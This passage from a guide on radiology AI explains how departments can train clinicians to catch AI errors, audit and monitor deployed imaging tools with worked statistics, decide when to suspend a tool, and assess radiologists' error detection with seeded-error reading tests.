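**Students** should read every case before seeing the AI output. The abnormalities must be ones a student could find alone, such as a large pneumothorax. Otherwise, the exercise will only show that students can't yet read X-rays. The teacher then discusses each wrong output with the group and asks those who changed a correct answer what persuaded them.

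**Residents** need repeated practice, so their cases come in sets of about 40. A typical set might have 14 scans with AI marks, two of them false, and 26 without marks, four of which show disease the AI missed. The AI is then wrong about equally often on marked and unmarked scans, so residents can't guess the answer from whether there is a mark. The first set should open with ten correct outputs, so that residents start with a fair impression of the tool. In later sets the number of errors should vary, and an occasional set should contain none.

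Between sets, residents can sort library cases twice a year and, once they know the tool, predict its failures. They should also read at least one clinical session a week with the AI output hidden until they have committed to their own interpretation. A resident who often misses abnormalities in these unaided readings needs more teaching in image interpretation before more practice with AI errors.

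**Practising radiologists** who receive a new tool should first spend half an hour learning what it is for, which version the hospital has and where it is known to be weak. They then read the 60 cases in two sittings. Most of the AI errors in these cases are misses, because experienced readers in the reader studies coped better with false marks than with cancers the AI had left unmarked. At three minutes a case, the reading takes three hours per radiologist, or 120 hours for a department of 40. Another 20 cases six months later, three of them with wrong outputs, would show whether the benefit has lasted.

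After a software update, the department can run the old and new versions on its stored cases and choose ten on which they disagree. If the output is yes or no, exactly one version is right in each of these cases. Five should be new errors and five should be old errors that the update corrected, so that radiologists also stop distrusting the tool where it has improved. The other 20 are cases that both versions got right. A small hospital may not have ten such disagreements among its cases, but it could borrow some from other hospitals that have installed the same update.

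## Auditing a deployed model on local patients

Published figures are only a rough guide to where a tool fails, so a department has to find out for itself before it can teach its radiologists. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* tested one product against CT at hospitals in two countries and found that its accuracy varied between centres. Portable machines, patient mix or image processing might explain the differences, but the study could not show which did.

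A local audit is a documented check of a deployed model on the department's own patients. Its main purpose is to learn whether the tool works, though García-Hidalgo would also accept one as proof of competence. A radiologist can lead the audit described here with help from a second reader, a third reader to settle disagreements, an imaging IT colleague who can extract the AI outputs, and a statistician for a few hours.

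### Planning the audit

The team first writes down a question it can answer by counting, such as whether version 3.2 of the haemorrhage tool finds at least 85% of fresh bleeds on adults' emergency head CTs. If the hospital installed an update during the period, the team should audit the two versions separately. The team must also set the 85% minimum before it sees the result, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick a minimum the tool has passed. The American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a guideline on imaging AI in 2026. In the text put to its council, the ACR advises practices to agree on acceptable performance before they test a tool, and to keep an inventory that records each tool's version.

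The next step is to define the target finding, including its minimum size and age. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026) audited a nodule tool on 650 consecutive scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. They counted errors on "actionable" nodules separately and generally defined these as 6 mm or larger, but two of their published examples of missed actionable nodules measure 4 mm and 2 mm. If the count included many such cases, it overstates the tool's errors under the stated definition. Two readers can find this kind of ambiguity early by applying the definition separately to ten scans and comparing their answers.

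The team then lists every eligible scan from the period. It should use the hospital's own records, because the AI's log omits scans that never reached it. The team counts scans without an AI result separately. From the rest, the readers take all the flagged scans and a random sample of the unflagged ones, which a spreadsheet can select. Without the unflagged scans, the team can count false alarms but can't estimate misses. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends a similar random sample for AI that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist.

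For the reference standard, two radiologists read each selected scan without seeing the AI output, the original report or each other's answers, and a third settles disagreements. The scans should be in random order so that the readers can't guess from the order which ones the AI flagged. Later scans and operation notes can help with difficult cases. For cases that remain doubtful, the team should calculate the results twice, counting them once as diseased and once as healthy.

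### A worked example

Suppose the tool processed 2,000 scans and flagged 200. The readers review all 200 and confirm bleeding in 140. They also review a random 300 of the 1,800 unflagged scans and find bleeding in three. That sample is one-sixth of the unflagged scans, so the tool probably missed about 18 bleeds (3 × 6) in total.

| | Bleeding | No bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 60 | 200 |
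| Unflagged | about 18 | about 1,782 | 1,800 |
| Total | about 158 | about 1,842 | 2,000 |

Three figures follow from the table:

- sensitivity = 140 ÷ 158 = 89%
- specificity = 1,782 ÷ 1,842 = 97%
- positive predictive value = 140 ÷ 200 = 70%

*ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations, advises departments to report measures that describe the tool as well as those, like the last, that depend on how common the disease is locally. A common mistake is to calculate sensitivity from the reviewed scans alone. That gives 140 out of 143, or 98%, because it includes every detected bleed but only a sixth of the missed ones.

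The estimate of 18 rests on three scans, and another random 300 might easily have contained one or six. A 95% confidence interval shows how much this matters. The usual textbook formula works badly for rare events, and here its lower limit would be a negative number of misses. The Wilson method avoids this:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the proportion of misses found (3 ÷ 300), n is the number of scans reviewed (300) and z is 1.96. The formula gives a range of 0.34% to 2.90%, or about 6 to 52 misses among the 1,800 unflagged scans. The sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 73% (140 ÷ 192) to 96% (140 ÷ 146). The specificity stays at about 97% across this range because a few dozen misses make little difference among more than 1,800 healthy patients.

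The team wanted to know whether the tool finds at least 85% of bleeds, and it still doesn't know. Reading more unflagged scans would help. If the same 1% of them contained a bleed, the ranges would be:

| Unflagged scans reviewed | Misses found | Likely total misses | Sensitivity in these patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 6 to 52 | 73–96% |
| 900 | 9 | 9 to 34 | 80–94% |
| 1,800 | 18 | 18 | 89% |

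The second range is somewhat too wide because the formula doesn't account for the readers having seen half of all the unflagged scans. At three minutes a scan, each reader needs 25 hours for the original 500 and would need another 75 for the remaining 1,500.

Even that would show only how the tool performed on these patients. The hospital wants to predict how it will perform on future patients, and detecting 140 of 158 bleeds is compatible with a long-run sensitivity of 83% to 93%. Past a certain point, the number of patients with the disease limits the audit's precision, and the only way to include more of them is to run the audit for longer or add hospitals.

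### Splitting the results by subgroup

Suppose the hospital has a new scanner, and the readers review every scan from its first month. Twenty patients had a bleed, and the tool found 18. Its sensitivity in this sample is 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 70% to 97%. On this scanner, the tool could be missing anywhere from one bleed in 33 to nearly one in three.

| Patients with the disease | Found by the tool | 95% interval for sensitivity |
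|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70–97% |
| 80 | 72 | 81–95% |
| 200 | 180 | 85–93% |

A subgroup result can be based on few patients even when an audit includes many scans. By a common formula, estimating a proportion to within five percentage points requires a sample of about 384. If 5% of patients have the disease, a sample of 400 scans includes only 20 patients with it, so the audit would estimate the alert rate quite well but the sensitivity poorly.

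The team should choose two or three subgroups in advance, guided by the failures that other hospitals have reported. If it tested 20 subgroups at the conventional 5% significance level, it should expect about one to look abnormal by chance. If a small subgroup has a worrying result, the team should collect more cases from it. It should not assume that the model is working well in a small subgroup because the first results are reassuring.

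### Reading the failures and deciding what to do

The readers now have 63 confirmed errors, of which 60 are false alarms and three are misses. They should review them together, note any recurring feature, such as earlier brain surgery, and check whether it is just as common among the correct alerts.

Three misses are too few to reveal a pattern. The team can look for more by searching for patients whose bleed was first noticed on a later scan. Those cases belong in the teaching library, but adding them to the table would bias the estimate of sensitivity because the team didn't sample them at random.

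The department can keep using the tool if the whole interval is above the agreed minimum of 85%, and should restrict or suspend it if the whole interval is below. In the example the interval includes 85%, so it is sensible to keep the tool, tell radiologists that its sensitivity is unconfirmed, and extend the audit.

Sometimes a department can correct a fault without giving up the tool. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends adjusting the decision threshold where necessary, and recalibrating the tool locally where the product and the law allow it. A hospital shouldn't change these settings without involving the manufacturer.

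The write-up, which an assessor can later grade, should give the question, model version, dates, counts, confidence intervals, doubtful cases and decision. It should also set a date for the next audit, perhaps in a year, and list events that would bring it forward, such as a software update or a new scanner.

### Reference standards that favour the tool

Blinded reading is expensive, so many departments compare the AI output with the radiologist's original report and review only the disagreements. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that manual comparison with reports was fairly common because it is simple. Ten participants were not yet monitoring AI, mainly because many of their projects had not reached routine use.

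If the tool and the radiologist both overlook a bleed, they agree, and nobody reviews the scan. The problem gets worse when the radiologist wrote the report with the AI output on display, because the tool's silence may have contributed to the miss. The British mammography experiment gives a rough idea of the size of both effects. Its readers found 71% of AI-missed cancers when they read alone and 39% when they saw the AI's marks. If radiologists did the same with the 18 bleeds in the example, and reported all 140 that the tool found, the audit would come out like this:

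| Reference standard | Bleeds recorded | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review | 158 | 89% |
| Reports written without AI | 153 | 92% |
| Reports written with AI on display | 147 | 95% |

The tool is the same in every row. Three of the six extra points come from findings that radiologists would have missed even without the tool, and the other three come from the tool's influence on them. False alarms can also be counted as correct when radiologists accept them in their reports. If radiologists accepted ten of the 60 false alarms, the measured positive predictive value would rise from 70% to 75%.

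Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues' nodule audit had both weaknesses. All 18 reporting radiologists could see the AI results. The researchers acknowledge this as *incorporation bias*, meaning that the output being tested helped shape the standard it was tested against. A senior radiologist then reviewed the 546 scans on which the AI and the report differed in some way, but not the 104 on which they agreed. That radiologist agreed with the report in all but two cases. The reports may have been right, or the reviewer, who could see them, may have given them too much weight. The 84% disagreement rate includes differences in nodule size, number and position, so it does not measure how often nodules were missed.

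A reference standard can mislead even when the people who set it never saw the AI's output. In Baltay and colleagues' crossover study of November 2026, the AI had been trained on the same public collection of labelled knee X-rays that supplied the reference answers. Judged against those labels, seeing the AI's output turned 184 of the students' wrong answers into right ones and 59 right answers into wrong ones. Judged against the independent panel's grades, on the 27 images the panel could classify, it corrected 61 answers and made 40 wrong. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 images the panel could not settle, where students had changed their answers to match the collection's label after seeing the AI's output.

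The measured rate of over-reliance on the AI also halved, from 15.6% to 7.8%, partly because the second figure leaves out the doubtful images. The panel did not see the AI output, so the study doesn't measure the effect of reports written with the AI output visible. It shows that the same answers can support different conclusions about an AI tool, depending on who decides what is correct. An audit team should be wary of any test set whose labels come from the tool's own training collection.

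### Monitoring between audits

An audit measures a model's performance only for the months it covers. Between audits, a department needs less laborious ways to detect that something has changed, and some of the best require no reference standard.

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that its staff built and that run more than 10,000 times a week. Automatic alerts report technical failures daily, staff check usage and errors weekly, and every algorithm has an annual review. The weekly checks use *control charts*, which plot a figure over time with limits based on its normal variation.

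Any hospital can check whether a model is still producing results by comparing the number of AI results each week with the number of eligible scans. In one case, the count for an algorithm that maps nerve fibres on brain MRI dropped to zero because someone had changed the description of an image series and the routing rule no longer matched it. When the count for a prostate algorithm also fell to zero, staff discovered that another model already did the same job, and they retired the prostate algorithm.

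Changes in the output are harder to interpret. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray tools at two British hospital trusts, using 1,462 stored X-rays. For each type of finding, the system estimated how often the AI should report it in patients of a given age and sex. A cumulative sum chart then added up the departures from that estimate. Random departures tend to cancel out, but a lasting shift accumulates until the total crosses a limit.

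Most findings stayed stable, but four charts signalled a change, such as one tool reporting more masses in the middle of the chest. Luis and colleagues set each chart's limit to give about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and they accept that some signals may be due to chance. A hospital with 20 independent charts with these limits would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing had changed. After a signal, someone should look at the scans before concluding that the tool is at fault.

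The researchers also recorded how often readers accepted the AI output over ten sessions. The rate was steady at one trust, but at the other they estimated from their model that it rose from about 70% to just over 80%. This could be growing automation bias, or the readers could have learned when the tool was right. Nobody can tell without a reference standard, but a rise like this is a good reason to test the readers on cases that the AI got wrong.

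The project also lost data because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The team tried to extract the second trust's data too late, so it could not analyse image quality or AI output there. Before monitoring begins, a department should agree with its supplier on a storage period long enough for missed disease to be discovered.

### Automated comparison and registries

Language models can now compare far more radiology reports with AI output than an audit team could. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), Flanders, Peng and colleagues used nine language models to check a Viz.ai haemorrhage tool on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. Two radiologists read 1,726 of the report summaries, mostly those on which the tool and the language models disagreed. They judged 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to show whether the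 patient had a bleed. Some of the language models' errors followed a simple pattern, such as classifying scalp bruising as bleeding inside the skull.

The choice of language model also changed the tool's apparent performance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the tool scored 0.52 when GPT-4o alone labelled the reports and 0.57 when all nine models voted on the labels. The researchers prefer the vote, but the higher score shows only that the labels agree better with the tool, not that they are more accurate. A hospital that switches language models could therefore see the tool's score change even though the tool is the same.

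Flanders and colleagues also describe a larger project by Rohren and colleagues, which covered 332,809 head CTs from 37 practices. Rohren's team manually checked 200 scans that the tool had flagged and found no ambiguous reports. This check provides little evidence about the reports on unflagged scans, where any bleeds the tool missed would be.

The ACR's registry, Assess-AI, works in a similar way. Hospitals submit AI results, de-identified reports and scan details. Language models extract the findings from the reports, and the registry returns the rate of agreement with the AI alongside national figures. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* call the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked them. The registry covers 12 uses, including haemorrhage, lung clots, pneumothorax and neck fractures. Staff can use their own system to open scans where the AI and the report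 disagree.

*ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) recommends that departments check the agreement rate monthly and decide in advance what level triggers a review of cases. In one of its scenarios, agreement dips after a scanner upgrade, and filtering the results by scanner and software version reveals the link. Registries are best at detecting this kind of change. A sudden change in agreement is informative even if the labels are imperfect, as long as they are imperfect in the same way before and after. The agreement rate itself is less trustworthy because the radiologists who wrote the reports may have seen the AI output, and a national average has the same bias.

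Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that only four health systems were fully live after the registry's launch in late 2024, with dozens more preparing to join. On 3 December 2026 the non-profit device tester ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to build a second American source of data, a public monitoring tool based on 12 months of data on AI devices in hospitals. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so results will take some time.

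### When to suspend a tool

The ACR's guideline tells practices to decide who has the authority to take a tool offline, and to consider specific stop rules. Its examples concern children: a marked fall in performance, repeated routing of their scans to the wrong tool, and a persistently high rate of overrides. It sets no numerical limits, so each department has to choose its own. A department might start from rules like these:

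| Event | First action | Condition for returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| A result appears on the wrong patient's scan | Suspend the tool everywhere | IT or the manufacturer has fixed the fault, and test scans display correctly |
| Unprocessed scans look like negative ones | Hide all output and identify the affected scans | Every failure produces a visible message |
| The alert rate leaves its control limits two weeks running | Keep the tool and review 50 recent outputs | Staff have explained the change |
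| The whole interval for sensitivity is below the minimum in one patient group | Suspend the tool for that group | A new audit reaches the minimum |
| The manufacturer releases an update | Run it on stored cases before switching over | Radiologists have reviewed the new errors |

The person in charge of the tool must be able to apply the first two rules at night without waiting for a committee. The others allow time for discussion. Where possible, the hospital should keep the suspended tool running with its output hidden, so that staff can test whether a repair has worked.

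Suspending an AI tool can slow work. When a Mayo Clinic algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. Perkins (2026), in *Ethical AI in Radiology*, reports a British example from Susan Shelmerdine of University College London. After AI began to prioritise chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer, the share of patients who had a CT within 72 hours of an abnormal X-ray rose from 19.2% to 46.5%, but the service ended in 2025. Shelmerdine argues that hospitals should plan how to withdraw a tool before they adopt it, and maintain staff skills while they use it.

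### Telling the manufacturer and the regulator

One hospital may see a rare error once, while the manufacturer could see it 50 times if every customer reported it, but few customers do. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, quotes Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist and regulatory consultant, who estimates that radiologists disagree with AI in up to 5% to 10% of reports and says that very few of these disagreements reach the published record. Busy radiologists won't search the documentation for an email address for reporting errors, and some fear that a recorded disagreement could count against them.

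Peter Mildenberger, a German radiologist, is leading a pilot project to put a reject button in the image viewer. The button makes it easy to report disagreements with the tool, but somebody must still check the rejected outputs, because the radiologist may be wrong. Harvey looks for trends in these disagreements. The tool probably has a problem if everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with it, but if only one person does, that person may be at fault. However, the lone dissenter might also be the only radiologist still searching the whole scan.

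A useful report to the manufacturer includes the software version, scanner, image series, output as displayed, confirmed diagnosis, any effect on the patient's care, and the number of similar scans the tool processed. Hospitals shouldn't assume that manufacturers will look for problems themselves. According to Perkins, Dutch inspectors visited 13 manufacturers in 2023 and 2024, and none met the requirements for monitoring products after sale.

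Hospitals may also have to report errors that harmed a patient, or could have, to the regulator. In the United States, if a device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. The ACR wants practices to check whether possible safety events need reporting and to keep a documented process for reporting them. In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act will add a reporting duty in 2028. These reports can't replace audits, because staff report few device problems and can't report a miss that nobody has noticed.

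### Hospitals with few cases

A small hospital may see only 20 patients a year with the disease that a tool looks for. As the scanner example showed, 18 detections out of 20 would leave a range of 27 percentage points for the tool's sensitivity. If five such hospitals used the same version and the same audit protocol, they could pool 100 patients, and 90 detections would narrow the range to between 83% and 94%. The interview study suggests using regional networks to support smaller hospitals in this way.

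A pooled figure can hide poor detection at one site. If four of the hospitals each detected 19 of 20 and the fifth detected 14, the total would still be 90 of 100. Each hospital should see its own count beside the others, and a site that stands out should review its missed cases and how its scans reach the tool.

Kicky van Leeuwen, who runs a Dutch register of health AI, questions whether every hospital needs its own test. She gives the example, reported by Perkins, of more than 20 Dutch hospitals that have fracture-detection software and each tested it locally first, although no hospital would retest an approved drug on its own patients. She also accepts that AI is unusually sensitive to changes in scanners, software and patients. Hospitals could therefore reasonably share a large study of each version's accuracy, while each checks for itself that the tool receives the right images, returns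 a result for every scan and raises about as many alerts as expected.

A small department can also start from known diagnoses. It could list every patient from the past three years whose final diagnosis was a lung clot and look up what the tool showed on the first scan. This takes far less reading than a search through unflagged scans, and it estimates sensitivity directly. However, it misses patients who were never diagnosed, so the estimate will probably be too high.

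Registry membership may be affordable as well. Assess-AI charges $1,500 for the smallest practices, plus a one-time registration fee of $500 for newcomers to the ACR's registries. A department that can't afford this can keep 50 scans with confirmed diagnoses, run them after every update and compare the results with the previous version's. The comparison will show whether the tool has started to give different answers on the same images, although 50 scans are too few to establish its accuracy.

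## Testing whether a clinician can detect AI errors

An audit shows a department how often its AI tool is wrong, but not which of its radiologists would notice the errors. To find that out, an assessor has to observe how the radiologists respond to the tool's advice. Asking them how much they trust the tool is not enough, because measures of trust do not reveal whether people accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong (Raees and Papangelis, 2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*).

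### What each form of assessment can prove

| Assessment | What a good result proves | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Knowledge of terms, intended use and known weaknesses | Behaviour in front of a scan |
| Critical appraisal of a study | Ability to judge whether published results apply locally | Catching a wrong output |
| Reading test with seeded errors | Rejecting wrong output and accepting right output on a fixed set of cases | Vigilance at work; noticing that a model is failing |
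| Observed station | Ability to justify a disagreement with the AI and choose the next step | Consistency, since there is time for only a few cases |
| Workplace observation | Safe use of the tool on the patients the observer happened to see | Errors that did not occur during the observation |
| Graded local audit | Ability to measure a tool's performance on local patients | Catching a wrong output on the next scan |

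Written questions cost little and can cover many topics. An examiner could plan them using the list of competencies by role that Kitamura and colleagues published. Critical appraisal is more demanding. For example, the examiner might describe an audit in which radiologists had seen the AI results before writing the reports used as the reference standard, and ask whether this makes the tool look better or worse.

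In an observed station, an examiner watches the candidate work through a few cases and asks for reasons. When Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gave advanced residents wrong risk estimates, the residents' median confidence in the AI fell from 5 out of 5 to 1, and their decisions stayed accurate. They acknowledge that accuracy alone can't show whether the residents re-examined the case or simply dismissed the AI. An examiner can find out by asking what in the findings contradicted the estimate. The examiner could also give the candidate an AI-drafted report that omits a finding, and ask them to correct it and say whom they would tell about the fault.

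Workplace observation is the only form of assessment that uses current patients. A supervisor grades a trainee by how much supervision they still need, from checking every report before it goes out to checking only when asked. Because AI errors are rare, the supervisor may not see the trainee face one. At the invented Hospital A, where the tool misses five patients per 1,000 scans, a supervisor who watches a trainee read 50 scans has a 78% chance of seeing no misses. The supervisor may therefore certify that the trainee uses the tool safely after watching them work almost entirely with correct output.

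For most radiologists, the reading test comes closest to measuring the skill that protects individual patients. Those who will monitor an AI tool for their department should also complete an audit.

### What examining bodies do now

Since 2021, the UK curriculum has expected radiology trainees to be able to appraise AI, but as of October 2025 no examination or appraisal tested this. That month, a group of mostly trainees and fellows published *Radiology AI training and assessment*, which suggests how each existing assessment could change. The main examination is the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR), which has several parts.

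| UK assessment | Suggested change |
|---|---|
| FRCR part 1 (anatomy and physics) | Add basic AI terms and principles, perhaps as a matching exercise |
| FRCR part 2A (single-best-answer questions) | Add critical appraisal of AI |
| FRCR part 2B (reporting and oral examination) | Show AI output with the images, some of it wrong |
| On-call test, before trainees report urgent scans at night | Keep it free of AI, to check that juniors can read unaided |
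| Annual progression review | Require AI training or an AI audit; use existing workplace assessment forms for AI tools |
| Final progression review | Include evidence such as an AI audit or research project |

The part 2B suggestion comes closest to a test of error detection. If five of the 25 X-rays in its short-case section carried a wrong AI output and a candidate caught four, the candidate's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%. Such a section would give trainees a reason to practise, but five errors are too few to certify an individual candidate. The review also raises the question of whether candidates should have AI in the examination at all. Examiners could test candidates both with and without it by recording their answers before and after showing the AI output.

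The American Board of Radiology intends to examine candidates on AI once it becomes an expected part of effective practice. *A Few FAQs About the ABR and AI* explains that AI use is changing quickly and unevenly across thousands of hospitals, so the board cannot determine a standard level of knowledge and skill. RSNA reports that the board's oral examination will return in 2028. Examiners will use a standard set of cases and detailed scoring guides, according to Radiology Business' *American Board of Radiology doing away with written certifying exam*, so the format would suit an observed station on AI. However, the board prohibits the use of generative AI to produce examination content, as Kaufman, Canon and Wagner (2026) confirm in *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards*. This rule would probably allow marks made by a detection tool, but it might exclude a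 genuine AI-drafted report.

The European Diploma in Radiology, an optional qualification, tests AI only as knowledge. Its 2020 blueprint gave AI and informatics two of the 78 multiple-response questions. In Australia and New Zealand, RANZCR's *Clinical Radiology Learning Outcomes* (2024) expects trainees to "be aware of possible failure modes" of machine learning. Most of its other AI outcomes begin with "discuss", "describe" or "outline", so a trainee could meet them all through written answers.

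The American board's objection is reasonable for a national examination, because candidates from hospitals without AI would be at a disadvantage and each product has its own weaknesses. Examiners could reduce the unfairness by inventing a tool, describing its purpose and known faults on one page, and testing everyone on its output. That would measure a general ability to question AI, so a hospital would still have to test its staff on the tools it owns.

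### A reading test with seeded errors

A department could start with 60 cases, including 12 in which the AI output is wrong. As in the training sets, most of the errors would be misses, and the AI would be wrong about as often on scans it marked as on those it left unmarked.

| AI output | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on the scan | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| No mark | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| Total | 48 | 12 | 60 |

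The test should use errors the department's own tool has made, on scans that nobody has used for teaching. Two specialists confirm every diagnosis without seeing the AI output, and the department leaves out any case on which they disagree. As in the teaching exercise that hides the AI output at first, the reader records one answer before the output appears and another after it. Unlike in the exercise, the reader gets no feedback until the end. At three minutes a case, the test takes three hours and is best split into two sittings.

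A reader rejects an AI output by giving a final answer that contradicts it. If the AI marks nothing on an image that contains an abnormality, the reader has to report the abnormality in the right place to reject that output, because marking a harmless shadow elsewhere would not help the patient.

Some of the wrong outputs in the test must be persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used the same order of answers with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 written questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. Physicians did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they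 thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and physicians may have rated the wrong answer's sources more highly because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, a test that uses only obvious errors would probably overestimate how well clinicians resist AI errors. For a detection tool, a persuasive error might be a high score and a neat outline around a blood vessel that looks like a nodule.

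The study also shows why a test needs seeded errors. Only 48 of its 736 decisions involved a correct physician and a wrong model, about one per physician. That is enough to study a group but not to assess an individual.

Recording each reader's answer before they see the AI output helps to separate the causes of failure. Suppose two readers each reject 8 of the 12 wrong outputs. One was right on all 12 before seeing the AI, then deferred to it on four. The other was right on eight, kept those answers, and could not find the abnormalities in the remaining four scans with or without the AI. The residents' study had no unaided reading, so it could not distinguish these causes. On cancers, the early-stage residents chose the right category only 44% of the time even when the AI estimate was sound, and the researchers suspect a gap in skill unrelated to the AI.

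This design can't detect reduced search, because it makes everyone search before the AI output appears. Raees and Papangelis found that, of 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, 20 used a multi-step design like this one and only four had people decide with the AI advice already in view. Twenty of the 22 also tested novices.

A department that displays AI output from the start should therefore add a second part to the test, in which readers see the output from the start. The two parts need different cases of similar difficulty. Half the readers can take set X with the output hidden at first and set Y with it shown from the start, while the other half do the reverse. If readers as a group find fewer unmarked abnormalities when the output is shown from the start, the display is probably harming their search.

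### Why one rate is not enough

A radiologist who rejected every AI output would catch all 12 errors. The test therefore has to count how often a reader rejects right outputs as well as wrong ones. Here are two invented readers:

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 9 of 12 (75%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Right outputs rejected | 20 of 48 (42%) | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 37 of 60 (62%) | 53 of 60 (88%) |
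| d′ | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Reader A catches slightly more errors than reader B, but does so by distrusting the tool's output in general, and rejects nearly half of the output that is correct. If both readers kept the same rates at Hospital A, where the tool is wrong on 59 of 1,000 scans, reader A would catch about five more errors than reader B and overturn about 333 more correct outputs.

The overall percentage is also misleading. Someone who accepted every AI output without looking at the scans would get 48 of 60 decisions right (80%), well above A's score.

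The last row of the table comes from signal detection theory, a way of separating the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it for human oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The index of discrimination is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

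The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, higher percentages into positive numbers and lower ones into negative numbers. Any spreadsheet can do the conversion.

- Reader A: z(75%) − z(42%) = 0.67 − (−0.21) = 0.9
- Reader B: z(67%) − z(6%) = 0.43 − (−1.53) = 2.0

A reader who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they reject 5% of them or 95%. The formula fails when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) gives a standard correction, which replaces 0% with 0.5/n and 100% with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases used to calculate that rate. With this correction, a perfect score on the 60 cases gives a d′ of about 4.0.

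Assessors should report the two rates alongside d′, because d′ alone doesn't show how many of the AI's errors a reader accepts. A third reader who rejected only four of the 12 wrong outputs and none of the right ones would have a d′ of 1.9, almost the same as B's, but would accept two-thirds of the AI's errors.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same theory to ten sets of decisions, four of them medical and none from radiology. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Those pooled rates imply a d′ of only about 0.4. This isn't directly comparable with the scores of readers A and B, which also include the easier cases in which they agreed with the AI from the start. People who did better without AI were not consistently better at judging its advice, which is a reason to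 test the two abilities separately.

### How little 12 errors can show

Reader A rejected 9 of 12 wrong outputs and reader B rejected 8. By the Wilson method used for audits, the 95% intervals for their true rates are 47% to 91% for A and 39% to 86% for B. These intervals overlap widely, so the test has not shown which reader is better at catching errors.

The test does show that A and B treat correct output differently. The interval for the share of correct outputs rejected is 29% to 56% for A and 2% to 17% for B. The difference in d′ could still be due to chance, since a standard approximation gives intervals of roughly 0.0 to 1.7 for A and 1.0 to 2.9 for B. If a department ranked its radiologists by d′ after one such test, the order would mostly reflect chance.

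Measuring a reader's error-detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 85 wrong AI outputs. If one output in five is wrong, the test needs 425 cases and 21 hours of reading. Few departments could spare the time or find that many confirmed errors.

Splitting the errors by type leaves even fewer in each group. Reader B might have rejected all four false marks but caught only four of the eight misses. The assessor should look at the two types separately because they call for different practice. However, eight misses are too few to establish a weakness, so a score of four should only prompt further checks.

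Pooled results are more reliable than individual ones. If 20 radiologists each judge the same 12 wrong outputs, the department has 240 decisions, enough to show whether the group is worse at catching the AI's misses than its false marks. The result may not hold for other errors, though, because every reader sees the same 12.

### Setting a pass mark

One way to set a pass mark is to compare candidates with each other. The European Board of Radiology's *All about the examination* explains that the European Diploma's pass mark is the average score minus one standard deviation, within fixed limits, which are 55% and 70% for the part that tests clinical reasoning. Without the lower limit, a weak group of candidates would produce a low pass mark. The lower limit matters when testing for AI errors, because a whole department may have picked up the habit of deferring to its tool. A small department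 also has too few people for a stable average.

A fixed standard suits a department better. In the Angoff method, which many examiners use, each member of a panel looks at every case and estimates how many of 100 barely competent radiologists would get it right. If the average estimates for the 12 wrong outputs, as proportions, add up to 7.8, the pass mark is 8. The panel does the same for the right outputs, and the reader has to meet both standards. A department could reasonably start by requiring readers to reject at least 8 of the 12 wrong outputs and no more than 5 of the 48 right ones, in which case reader B would pass and reader A would fail.

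A department can set a stricter limit on wrongful rejections when the AI tool is very good. Berger and colleagues' model shows that people should lean towards accepting advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are, and towards rejecting it when the AI is less accurate.

The diploma's rule on unsafe answers is also worth copying. Examiners can label an answer "unsafe" if the error would have a major impact on the patient, and a candidate with more than one unsafe case fails regardless of their total score. In the AI test, a candidate might give an unsafe answer by finding a large pneumothorax unaided and then withdrawing the finding because the AI marked nothing.

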